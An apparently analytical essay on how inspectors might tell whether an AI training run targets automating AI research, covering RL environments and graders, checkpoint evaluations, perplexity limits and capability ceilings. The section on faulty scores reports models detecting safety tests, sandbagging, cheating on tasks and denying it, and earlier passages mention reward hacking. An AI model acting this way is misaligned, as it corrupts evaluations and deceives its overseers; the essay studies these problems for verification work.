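Even research logs in the data mixture wouldn't show whether the company wanted the model to assist its researchers or replace them. The absence of logs would be even weaker evidence of the company's purpose, because it could leave them out of training and let the finished model read them on the research cluster instead.

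## Do reinforcement learning environments show that a model is being built to do AI research?

During post-training, the coding assistant learned to finish jobs, mostly by practising in reinforcement learning environments. These environments include a written rule for what counts as success, which a text corpus lacks, so they may be a better guide to what the developer wanted.

### How an environment works

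An environment consists of the actions a model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and the setting where it takes them, such as a file system or a copy of a website. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for Epoch AI's newsletter, describe a task as a prompt and a grader.

Suppose a script trains a small language model to a certain loss in 10 minutes on one chip. The prompt gives the coding assistant two hours to make the script faster. The assistant has a text editor, a command line and the chip. The grader then runs the edited script on a clean machine. The reward is 1 − t/10 if the script reaches the required loss in t minutes and t is less than 10, and zero otherwise.

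The assistant attempts the task several times, and the training code compares the attempts. One common method gives each attempt an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards.

| Attempt | Result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Script takes 5 minutes | 0.5 | +1.59 |
| 2 | Script takes 8 minutes | 0.2 | +0.12 |
| 3 | No improvement | 0 | −0.86 |
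| 4 | Faster, but misses the required loss | 0 | −0.86 |

The training code then adjusts the weights to make the assistant more likely to work as it did in attempt 1 and less likely to work as it did in attempts 3 and 4. If all four attempts had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the assistant would learn nothing. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that a model already solves at least 2% or 3% of the time.

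Speeding up a training script is a small piece of AI research. The company Prime Intellect has offered outsiders bounties for building reinforcement learning environments for this kind of work, including one in which a model tries to train a small language model as fast as possible.

### What a grader reveals

Pre-training text includes bad code and mistaken arguments that the developer never chose individually. But somebody had to write or buy the grader in a reinforcement learning environment, and in doing so decided which results to reward.

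*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes a typical grader for software work. The reward is zero if the model's changes break any existing test, and otherwise it is the share of the requested checks that the new code passes. A model that passes 3 of 12 checks gets 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but breaks one of 100 existing tests gets zero. An inspector could infer from this rule that the developer wanted a model that carries out a request without damaging the rest of the program.

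Other graders are rubrics in ordinary language that a second model applies. A rubric for judging whether the agent chose the experiment most likely to distinguish between two hypotheses would be much more direct evidence of a research aim than a test of whether code works.

Graders are still imperfect evidence of what a developer wanted, because models can score well without doing the task. In coding environments, for example, a model may look up the answer in a later version of the same codebase. Interviewees consistently told Barber and Denain that resistance to such tricks was the most important quality of an environment. Even a perfect grader would show only which skill the developer rewarded, and that skill could serve a customer or the company's own researchers.

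### What laboratories buy and build

SemiAnalysis reports that more than 35 companies sell environments and that a copy of a website for agents to practise on often costs about $20,000. OpenAI has bought hundreds of these. Barber and Denain found that individual tasks mostly cost between $200 and $2,000, and that exclusive rights cost four or five times as much as shared ones. Investors are still backing new suppliers. Insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were among those who funded Bespoke Labs in July, according to *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026).

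Estimates of total spending on environments differ widely. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. Wing VC, which invests in this market, estimates in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments, and that this will grow three- to fivefold into 2026. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is possible spending on all environments and the second covers only some suppliers. At the usual prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks.

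An inspector would have less to read if laboratories bought fewer, better tasks. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* predicts that laboratories will do so, though Mechanize builds environments and would benefit from higher prices.

None of these figures gives the share of tasks that concern software or machine learning. Barber and Denain's interviewees could only rank the fields, with code and mathematics the most common and office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records, growing quickly. The laboratories' own documents add little. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning, but its training section names no environments. The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions "targeted training for professional environments", which presumably means office work.

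Purchase records would also give an inspector a distorted picture, because laboratories build some environments themselves. They do this partly to keep their training priorities confidential and partly because they know certain fields better than any supplier. Barber and Denain give AI research as an example of such a field. An inspector who relied on invoices could find the environments for spreadsheets and shopping websites but miss the ones for AI research.

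### Tasks that resemble AI research

Some tasks of this kind are public. METR's RE-Bench and OpenAI's MLE-bench and PaperBench appeared in 2024 and 2025, and *ResearchGym* (2026) and *PostTrainBench* (2026) include more demanding ones.

| Task set | What the model has to do | What the grader measures |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Solve seven research engineering problems, such as making a program for AI chips run faster | Speed, loss or accuracy, compared with an expert's solution |
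| MLE-bench | Enter 75 past data-science competitions | Whether the entry would have won a medal |
| PaperBench | Reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch | Thousands of small requirements in a rubric |
| *ResearchGym* | Find a new method for the problem in a published paper, without seeing the paper's own method | Whether it beats strong human baselines |
| *PostTrainBench* | Post-train a small model in 10 hours on one chip | The small model's score on a chosen benchmark |

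Models now do very well on some AI research tasks. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in April 2026 the model made language-model training 52 times faster on average, compared with 17 times for Claude Opus 4.5. In September, GPT-6 Astra rebuilt biological AI models from published papers, and its versions reached 83% of the originals' performance, up from 69% for OpenAI's previous model.

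Agents have had more difficulty post-training a model from start to finish. At the end of May 2026, the best agent on Wizwand's *General Reasoning Average on PostTrainBench* averaged 31.9%, while the developers' own post-trained versions of the small models averaged 44.8%. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) compared newer agents on the benchmark, including Meta-Train running GLM-5.2, which averaged 32.9%.

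These task sets began as tests, but a developer could also train on similar tasks. A developer may run such tests only for safety reasons, so an inspector who finds them in its files has to check whether the developer ever used the scores to update the model's weights.

Researchers have also built environments to train models to do AI research. In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) had GPT-5 propose 1,000 research topics, find a real dataset for each, and write the starter code and the grader. After automatic debugging, this process produced 555 working environments without any human labour. GPT-5 then attempted the tasks repeatedly, and smaller models were trained on about 17,000 of its better attempts. On one set of machine-learning research tasks, the average score of a model with 14 billion weights rose from 0.13 to 0.42, though results varied a lot between runs.

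The smaller models learned by imitation, so their training used no grader. Inspectors would have to ask about environments that supplied only examples, as well as those that supplied rewards.

Research tasks can also be hard to identify from their hardware use. Ordinary software tests finish in seconds, but a machine-learning task usually requires the agent to train a model, so each run of its code takes nearly 200 seconds on average. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, cut this to under 15 seconds by generating tasks with only 50 to 200 data points. Models trained on these tasks won medals in a smaller version of MLE-bench 20% to 67% more often than models that had only imitated worked solutions. An inspector looking for tasks that occupy AI chips for minutes at a time would miss them.

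### Would ordinary customers explain the tasks?

Much machine-learning work is routine commercial work. One of Zhou and colleagues' synthetic tasks is to rate road damage from photographs, and many companies would pay for a model that could do it. Far fewer companies train large language models, so customer demand is a less likely explanation for a grader that rewards better pre-training methods.

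The explanation is weaker still if the developer stops its customers from using the skill. Zvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic has put countermeasures in Fable 5 because it doesn't want rivals to use the model for advanced machine learning that may be relevant to frontier training. A company with such a policy could hardly claim that thousands of tasks teaching a model to do frontier training were meant for its customers.

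Latent Space reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called GPT-6 Astra the automated AI research intern he had wanted. OpenAI also sells Astra to the public. Research tasks in such a model's training environments would show that the developer wanted research ability, but they wouldn't rule out a commercial aim.

### Does general practice produce research skill?

Finding no research tasks in the environments would be reassuring only if a model needed such tasks to become good at AI research. Several experiments suggest that skills can spread well beyond the tasks a model practises on.

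Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion weights, on 1,700 ordinary software and command-line tasks. They then tested it on benchmarks that shared no tasks with the training set:

| Benchmark | What it asks for | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixes to real codebases | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | New features | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Hard command-line work, including data science | 67.4% | 82.0% |
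| Terminal-Bench 4 | Harder and longer tasks, some in machine learning | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | Complete systems, including some machine-learning engineering | 5.0% | 25.0% |

No training task was as long as the SWE-Marathon tasks, which can take an agent up to 10 hours. Mehta and colleagues read the model's attempts and concluded that it had mostly learned a way of finishing work rather than new facts. For example, the original model simplified a two-dimensional physics problem to one dimension and then checked its program against data based on the same mistake. The trained model made up a problem with a known answer and used it as an independent check, a habit that researchers also need when they run experiments.

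An earlier experiment at the same company, Surge AI, used training tasks further from programming. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 363 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web searches. None involved software engineering, yet the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%, and the share of attempts in which it ran formal tests nearly doubled. Ritchie and colleagues hypothesize that long tasks teach a model to keep track of its goals and check its work.

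The evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. SWE-Marathon has only 20 tasks, so the rise from 5% to 25% means four more successes in a single run. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), which also covers the office-work experiment, acknowledges that the team did only one full training run at that scale and lacked the paired data needed to calculate suitable confidence intervals for all the results. Surge AI sells training data, so it has an interest in showing that its tasks have broad benefits.

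*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) supports the same conclusion for short problems, using a different kind of experiment. It finds that training on chat prompts improved performance in mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics did. But the experiments used small models and single answers, not long tasks with tools. One supplier told Barber and Denain that training on mathematics tasks carries over to other skills less well than training on some alternatives.

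All of this concerns technical work whose answers a program can check. The think tank IFP divides AI research into software engineering and research taste, the ability to decide which experiments are worth trying. It finds that gains in software engineering appear to carry over to AI research, but the evidence on taste is less clear, and gains on checkable problems may not carry over to messy ones. If taste needs its own training, a developer aiming to fully automate AI research would have to build environments that reward it, and those environments would be better evidence of that aim than any coding task.

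A direct test would train two copies of one model with equal compute, one on general coding and the other on AI research, and then compare them on new research problems. None of these studies made that comparison. Cai and colleagues' results show that practising research helps small models, but not how much general coding practice would have helped them.

The answer affects how much an inspector learns from finding no research tasks. Suppose, as with the stronger record in the earlier example, that research tasks appear in 60% of prohibited runs and 5% of commercial ones, and that 10% of runs are prohibited. Among 1,000 runs, 40 prohibited and 855 commercial ones would have no research tasks, so finding none would lower the chance that a run is prohibited from 10% to about 4.5%. But if general practice works nearly as well as research tasks, a developer hiding a prohibited run's purpose can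 leave those tasks out with little loss in the model's research ability. If 90 of the 100 prohibited runs left them out, finding none would lower the chance only to about 9.5%.

### What a developer would have to declare

The number of environments would be a poor basis for a declaration, because the word has no fixed meaning. A copy of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains just one. A version name isn't enough either. In the sample log that Dean and Larsen provide, the only description of the environments behind one job is "rl-envs-v2". Thousands of tasks could sit behind such a name. For each family of similar tasks, an inspector would need:

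- the prompts and the graders themselves, including any rubric and the instructions to the model that applies it
- the tools and chips available to the model
- the number of tasks and attempts, and the pass rates at the start and end of training
- the compute spent on making attempts, running the environments and updating the weights
- whether the developer used the tasks for rewards, for examples to imitate or only for tests.

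The developer can hash each task and its grader before the model first attempts the task, though it can't commit to the attempts themselves in advance. Inspectors could later rerun the graders on a random sample of recorded attempts and compare the results with the logged rewards. They would also check that the compute declared for all the families adds up to the post-training total.

Dean and Larsen suggest that public reports on how companies use their compute describe perhaps 30 projects, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute each used. The same method suits inspectors sampling environments, because research tasks may be few but take a lot of compute to run, and a sample that gave every environment an equal chance could miss them.

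### The coding assistant's environments

Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize that developers spend about $2,400 on compute for each training task. If an H100 costs $2 an hour, that buys 1,200 chip-hours, or about 1.7×10²¹ FLOP at 40% of the chip's rated speed. The coding assistant's 6×10²⁵ FLOP of post-training would then cover about 35,000 tasks. At 15 minutes each, five inspectors could read them all in about a year, which is far more practical than reading 100 trillion tokens of text. The developer's declaration might look like this:

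| Family | Tasks | Share of post-training compute | What the graders reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs and new features | 24,000 | 55% | New code works and existing tests still pass |
| Command-line work | 8,000 | 25% | The machine ends in the requested state |
| Data science | 2,500 | 8% | Accurate predictions on new data |
| Training scripts | 500 | 12% | A language model reaches a set loss sooner |

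A simple random sample of 30 tasks would have about a 35% chance of including one from the last family, compared with about 98% for a sample weighted by compute. The 500 tasks used roughly five million chip-hours, worth about $10 million at the same price, so the company clearly cared about the skill. The inspector could ask to see contracts with customers who train their own language models, and check whether the terms of service allow them to use the assistant for that training.

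The graders are a more reliable guide to what the tasks train than the names of the families. Suppose 200 of the 24,000 repair tasks used the company's own training software, and their tests checked whether a new optimiser lowered the loss. Those would be research tasks, even though they were labelled as repair tasks. A random sample of 300 tasks from that family would have about a 92% chance of including at least one of them, but the inspector would have to read its grader closely to recognise it.

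The company could also drop every research task and keep the other 34,500 or so. Mehta and colleagues' evidence suggests the assistant might still get better at long technical jobs it had never practised, perhaps including work on training scripts. The inspector would find no grader that rewarded AI research, and would have to test the model to learn whether it could do such research.

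## Can tests of checkpoints show where a run is heading?

An inspector doesn't have to wait for the finished coding assistant to find out whether it can do AI research. The inspector can test the checkpoints one after another during training and extend the trend to the end of the run:

1. The two sides agree which checkpoints to test, perhaps one for every 10% of the planned compute. The developer hands over a hash of each as it is saved.
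2. During pre-training, the inspector measures each checkpoint's loss on text the developer has never seen. A raw pre-trained model follows instructions badly, so the inspector also gives a copy some brief extra training before setting it tasks.
3. During post-training, the inspector gives each checkpoint a set of tools and has it attempt every task several times.
4. The inspector plots the results against compute, fits a curve and extends it to the declared end of the run, with a margin for error.

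An inspector can measure what a checkpoint can do now but can only forecast what the finished model will do, and the forecast depends on the developer carrying out the rest of the training as declared. Neither the measurement nor the forecast establishes what the model is for. The coding assistant would get the same score whether its developer planned to sell it or to use a thousand copies to develop the next model. The inspector might learn a little more from an unusual pattern of scores. If the assistant is far better at AI research than other models that program equally well, its developer probably trained it for research. But the reinforcement learning environments would show that more directly.

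### Thresholds and tests for research ability

Developers have set levels of research ability at which they promise stronger safety measures. Anthropic's threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress" is one of them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defined others in their 2025 versions:

| Framework | What counts as reaching the level |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI plausibly makes progress twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much |
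| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

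Most of these describe what happens to a company's research once its staff have the model. An inspector can't observe that in a checkpoint nobody has used yet, so testers rely on substitutes.

The best known is the time horizon, which Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) introduced at METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 50 minutes, and the frontier had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the evaluators now do the calculation. They use more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and time skilled people on most of them. The model attempts each task six times. The evaluators then fit a curve of the form

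P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)ᵏ],

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and k is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on four-hour tasks.

Time-horizon estimates are imprecise. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a more recent doubling time of four months, and at that pace the interval covers about 14 months of progress. The error is somewhat smaller when testers compare two models on the same tasks, as an inspector with several checkpoints would. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

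Testing can also be too slow. An evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks. At the speed assumed so far, the coding assistant's post-training would occupy its 100,000 chips for about 17 days, so most of it could be over before the inspector had a first result. The developer would have to pause between checkpoints, or the inspector would have to use a shorter and less precise test.

METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks, and some that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America connects this weakness with reinforcement learning, which is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

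METR also tested an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, before Anthropic released the model in November. METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, largely because it did well at a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. The evaluators thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but said they were uncertain. They accessed the model through an API and received some information from Anthropic, which could review and edit their text.

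A model that can't replace researchers may still speed them up. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Inspectors could compare two checkpoints the same way, though the study was a pilot with a single task.

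Benchmark tasks are tidier than most real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Some of this gap may come from the projection, because Naam inferred the horizons from a general capability index. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its staff, none met the standard it expects of an employee. A treaty that banned models with a horizon above 40 hours would therefore have to name the tasks used to measure it, because the same model could be far above the limit on one set of tasks and far below it on another.

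### Forecasting the finished model

Pre-training loss is easier to forecast than any of these scores. It usually follows a power law,

L = E + A / Cᵃ,

where C is the compute used so far, E is the loss that would remain however long training went on, and A and a are constants that the inspector estimates from the data. Suppose the coding assistant's loss is 2.00 after 0.1% of pre-training, 1.80 after 1% and 1.64 after 10%. The second tenfold increase in compute brought 80% of the improvement that the first one did. If that continues, the last one should lower the loss by another 0.13, to about 1.51. Pre-training lasts about 69 days, and the inspector could make this forecast after a week. Small errors grow, however. If the third reading had been 1.65, the forecast would have been about 1.54.

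In 2023, OpenAI showed that the method can work over a much longer range by predicting GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. A checkpoint from the middle of a run needs a correction first, because developers usually lower the learning rate near the end of training, which reduces the loss further. Without that step, the checkpoint looks worse than it would if the developer had planned to end training there. To correct for this, the inspector can train a copy for a short time while lowering its learning rate, then test it.

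Predicting an ability from a loss is harder. Suppose a research task has 100 steps, and the model independently gets each one right with probability p. Its chance of finishing the task is p¹⁰⁰. If p rises from 95% to 99%, that chance rises from 0.6% to 37%. An inspector who recorded only finished tasks would have almost no warning of this jump, but would be able to anticipate it by also scoring individual steps.

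Reinforcement learning can also follow a regular curve. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri and colleagues (2025) fitted S-shaped curves to the early part of training and successfully predicted later results in a run of 100,000 chip-hours. Their forecasts concern problems like those the model was training on. An inspector can't use them to predict how a new family of environments would affect the model, or whether the developer will add one.

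There is less left to predict near the end of a run. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noticed that two unreleased models in charts from METR's assessment of Anthropic had the same dates as public ones, and inferred that each pair were different checkpoints of the same model. METR's account of the Mythos 5.2 snapshot supports this for one pair. The scores in each pair differed by only 1.6 to 1.7 points on Anthropic's capability index, or about three weeks of progress at the trend in the charts. These small differences are encouraging, but a warning so late in training would leave little time to act.

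### Perplexity as a yardstick

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using pre-training loss as a common measure for all developers. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that modern AI techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a definite milestone.

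Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of them as log-perplexity, which is the same as loss. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

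All of these values come from one fixed set of OpenAI's own code that the models had not seen in training. The set is small, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but he points out that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. An inspector watching only this number would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time. Mowshowitz also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

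Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 with the company's own loss curve and three objections: loss misses much of what makes a model capable because it ignores reinforcement learning, it is easy to game, and a limit on it would push developers to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports Anthropic's further concern in the reply that developers held at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train.

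The evidence for the first objection is strong, and it comes from Anthropic's capability index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the underlying method, item response theory, places models and benchmarks on one scale, so testers can compare models that took different tests. In its basic form,

expected score = 1 / [1 + e^(−s(C − D))],

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Sina Finance gives the index scores and losses that Anthropic published for four OpenAI models:

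| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 equal about nine months of progress at the trend dprkay used, and any forecast based on GPT-4o's loss would have missed them. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Loss is still somewhat informative. According to 机器之心, the unreleased model that Anthropic recorded in November had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Fable 5.2.

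The two measures can also diverge in the other direction. The 2026 drop in OpenAI's loss broke the earlier trend, but two capability indices showed no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens while working on a problem, a difference that perplexity doesn't measure.

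A developer could game a perplexity limit by making a strong model look like a poor predictor. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but because it assigns the letter a probability of zero, its loss on any text containing a Z is −log 0, which is infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones unless they read the training code and data, or trained a copy of the model to bring out abilities that the developer had obscured. A new tokenizer or a training objective other than predicting the next token could make it unclear whether the developer had cheated.

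Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared openly released reasoning models whose base models had similar perplexity. Their scores on Epoch's index rose 52% as fast as those of the open frontier, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If leading companies' models follow the same pattern, a perplexity limit that everyone obeyed could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, especially if a limit made post-training and extra computing at the time of use the only ways to improve. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pre-trained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still support the proposed limit as one part of a wider set.

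### When a score is wrong

Inspectors can't assume that a model takes their test for ordinary work. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Alignment evaluations examine how a model chooses to behave, for instance whether it deceives its user, so the figure isn't evidence that the model hid any skill. A model that suspects a test might even try harder. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

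OpenAI has reported the same difficulty with its newer models. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) describes remedies that include monitoring models during training and internal use, and making test environments more realistic, since an inconsistent tool response can reveal a test. An inspector could follow both suggestions by drawing test tasks from the developer's real queue of jobs. A more direct remedy is to suppress the internal signals associated with recognising a test. When Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. That suggests awareness of being tested had been improving its results, and that testers with access to the model's internals can partly remove the effect.

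A model may also perform below its ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do so by its own choice, or because a developer that wants to pass inspection has trained it to. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), from the UK institute and its collaborators, one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a team of auditors couldn't reliably identify them. Extra training worked better, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to bring out the sandbagging models' full ability. But training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

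That ambiguity matters if the inspector wants to accuse someone of cheating, but much less if the rule concerns what the model can do, because the higher score counts either way. A more serious problem is that someone has to supply a correct demonstration, which may not exist for a research problem that no human expert has solved. The models in the exercise were also deliberately built as examples, and a frontier model that was hiding an ability on its own initiative might respond differently to the training.

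Honest models can score badly too, if the tester gives them poor instructions or unsuitable tools. METR tries to avoid this by adjusting its setup on a small group of tasks before measuring performance on a separate, larger group, and by checking that the model had enough tokens to finish. Developers can help, as OpenAI did when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave METR a setup guide for OpenAI's coding software, the model's raw reasoning and an additional "railfree" version of the model. An inspector from a rival government would need similar help and would have less reason to trust it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance for audits and concludes that the top two are not yet feasible. These include the level at which auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

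Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models the UK institute tested on cybersecurity tasks broke the rules, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. METR (2026) detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts. Software and human reviewers can look for cheating and rescore the affected test runs, but if later checkpoints are better at cheating, part of the rise in scores will come from cheating rather than capability.

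A developer can also raise a score by training on tasks like those in the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered for the leading models of the time, so one or two extra successes could lengthen the measured horizon considerably. Keeping the tasks secret, as METR does, helps against memorised answers but not much against general practice at the same kind of work. But a model that passes a machine-learning test after such practice may really have become better at machine learning.

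### The case for a capability ceiling

If inspectors could trust such tests, they would not need to know a run's purpose. A rule could set a maximum score on a test of research ability and prohibit developers from training any model beyond it. The rule would apply equally to honest and secretive companies, and it would still apply if a company changed its plans. Checkpoints make the rule practical to enforce, because the developer could test them during training and stop when the score came close to the maximum.

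The inspector would need a margin below the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is a time horizon of 40 hours and the measurement may be wrong by a factor of two. A model measured at 20 hours could really be at 40, so training would have to stop there. With horizons doubling every four months, the uncertainty alone would set an honest developer back by about four months. The inspector would need a further margin to cover whatever the model might gain after the inspected run.

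The main objection is that a ceiling on research ability would also forbid ordinary products. Coding assistants are valuable because they can finish long technical jobs, and the same ability lets them run experiments. OpenAI already sells GPT-6 Astra, the model Pachocki called an automated research intern. A ceiling below Astra's level would take it off the market, while one above that level would let every laboratory keep using such models for research. Supporters can reply that a ceiling set at the current frontier would remove no existing products and would only delay later ones. But that ceiling would then be a limit on the pace of AI development, and a government that wanted commercial progress to continue would have little reason to agree to it.

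A narrower ceiling might do less commercial damage. It could limit research judgement, such as deciding which experiment is worth running, and leave programming ability unrestricted. Customers who want their billing software repaired don't need much research judgement, and METR's November results suggest that current models are still weak at it. But it is also the ability that testers measure worst. No program can grade it, experts disagree about it, and the merits of a research direction may take months to become clear. This ceiling would still keep some commercial products off the market, because drug companies and chip designers would pay for good research judgement too.

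## What can change after an inspected run has ended?

Some of an inspector's true findings about the coding assistant will last longer than others. The run took 3×10²⁶ FLOP, and nothing the company does later can change that. A capability evaluation applies only to the weights tested, with the tools and amount of inference the tester allowed. A finding that nobody is using the model for AI research could be out of date the next day.

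Ordinary safety testing has the same weakness, because it assumes that developers train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it. Oxford AIGI, a research group on AI governance, warned in January 2026 that evaluations become unreliable when a system keeps learning during use. The coding assistant doesn't learn on its own, but its developer can resume training at any time.

### How a finished model gets better

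*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much a developer could gain without repeating the main training. It sorts the known techniques into five types: tool use, better prompts, scaffolding (software that organises a model's work into steps), choosing among several answers, and generating new training data. It converts each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to multiply the training compute to get the same result. Most techniques gave a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

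For the coding assistant, 1% of the training compute is 3×10²⁴ FLOP, or about 21 hours on the cluster that trained it. A fivefold gain would make it perform as well on some task as a model trained with 1.5×10²⁷ FLOP. But the estimated gains come from particular benchmarks and can't simply be multiplied together. Many of the techniques have also become routine since 2023. The coding assistant already learned to use tools during post-training, so an inspector shouldn't expect another fivefold gain from giving it a command line.

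**Further fine-tuning.** AI agents can now do much of the work of fine-tuning a model. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examines 1,338 attempts by agents to post-train a base model, averaging about four training runs and 14 tests each. In one attempt, Claude Code trained four successive versions of a model and raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 10% to 65% within four hours.

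Gains from further training vary a lot by skill. In *PostTrainBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 raised base models' scores on function calling (giving other software correctly formed instructions) from 1.5% to 75.9%. On GPQA, a test of hard science questions, almost all the models trained by AI agents scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Base models have the most to gain because they haven't yet learned to follow instructions. A finished coding assistant would probably improve much less.

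**Reinforcement learning on new tasks** can improve even a finished model, as it did for Kimi K2.7 Code, which was trained on 1,700 ordinary technical tasks. Training on that many tasks would take about 3×10²⁴ FLOP, assuming the same compute per task as for the coding assistant.

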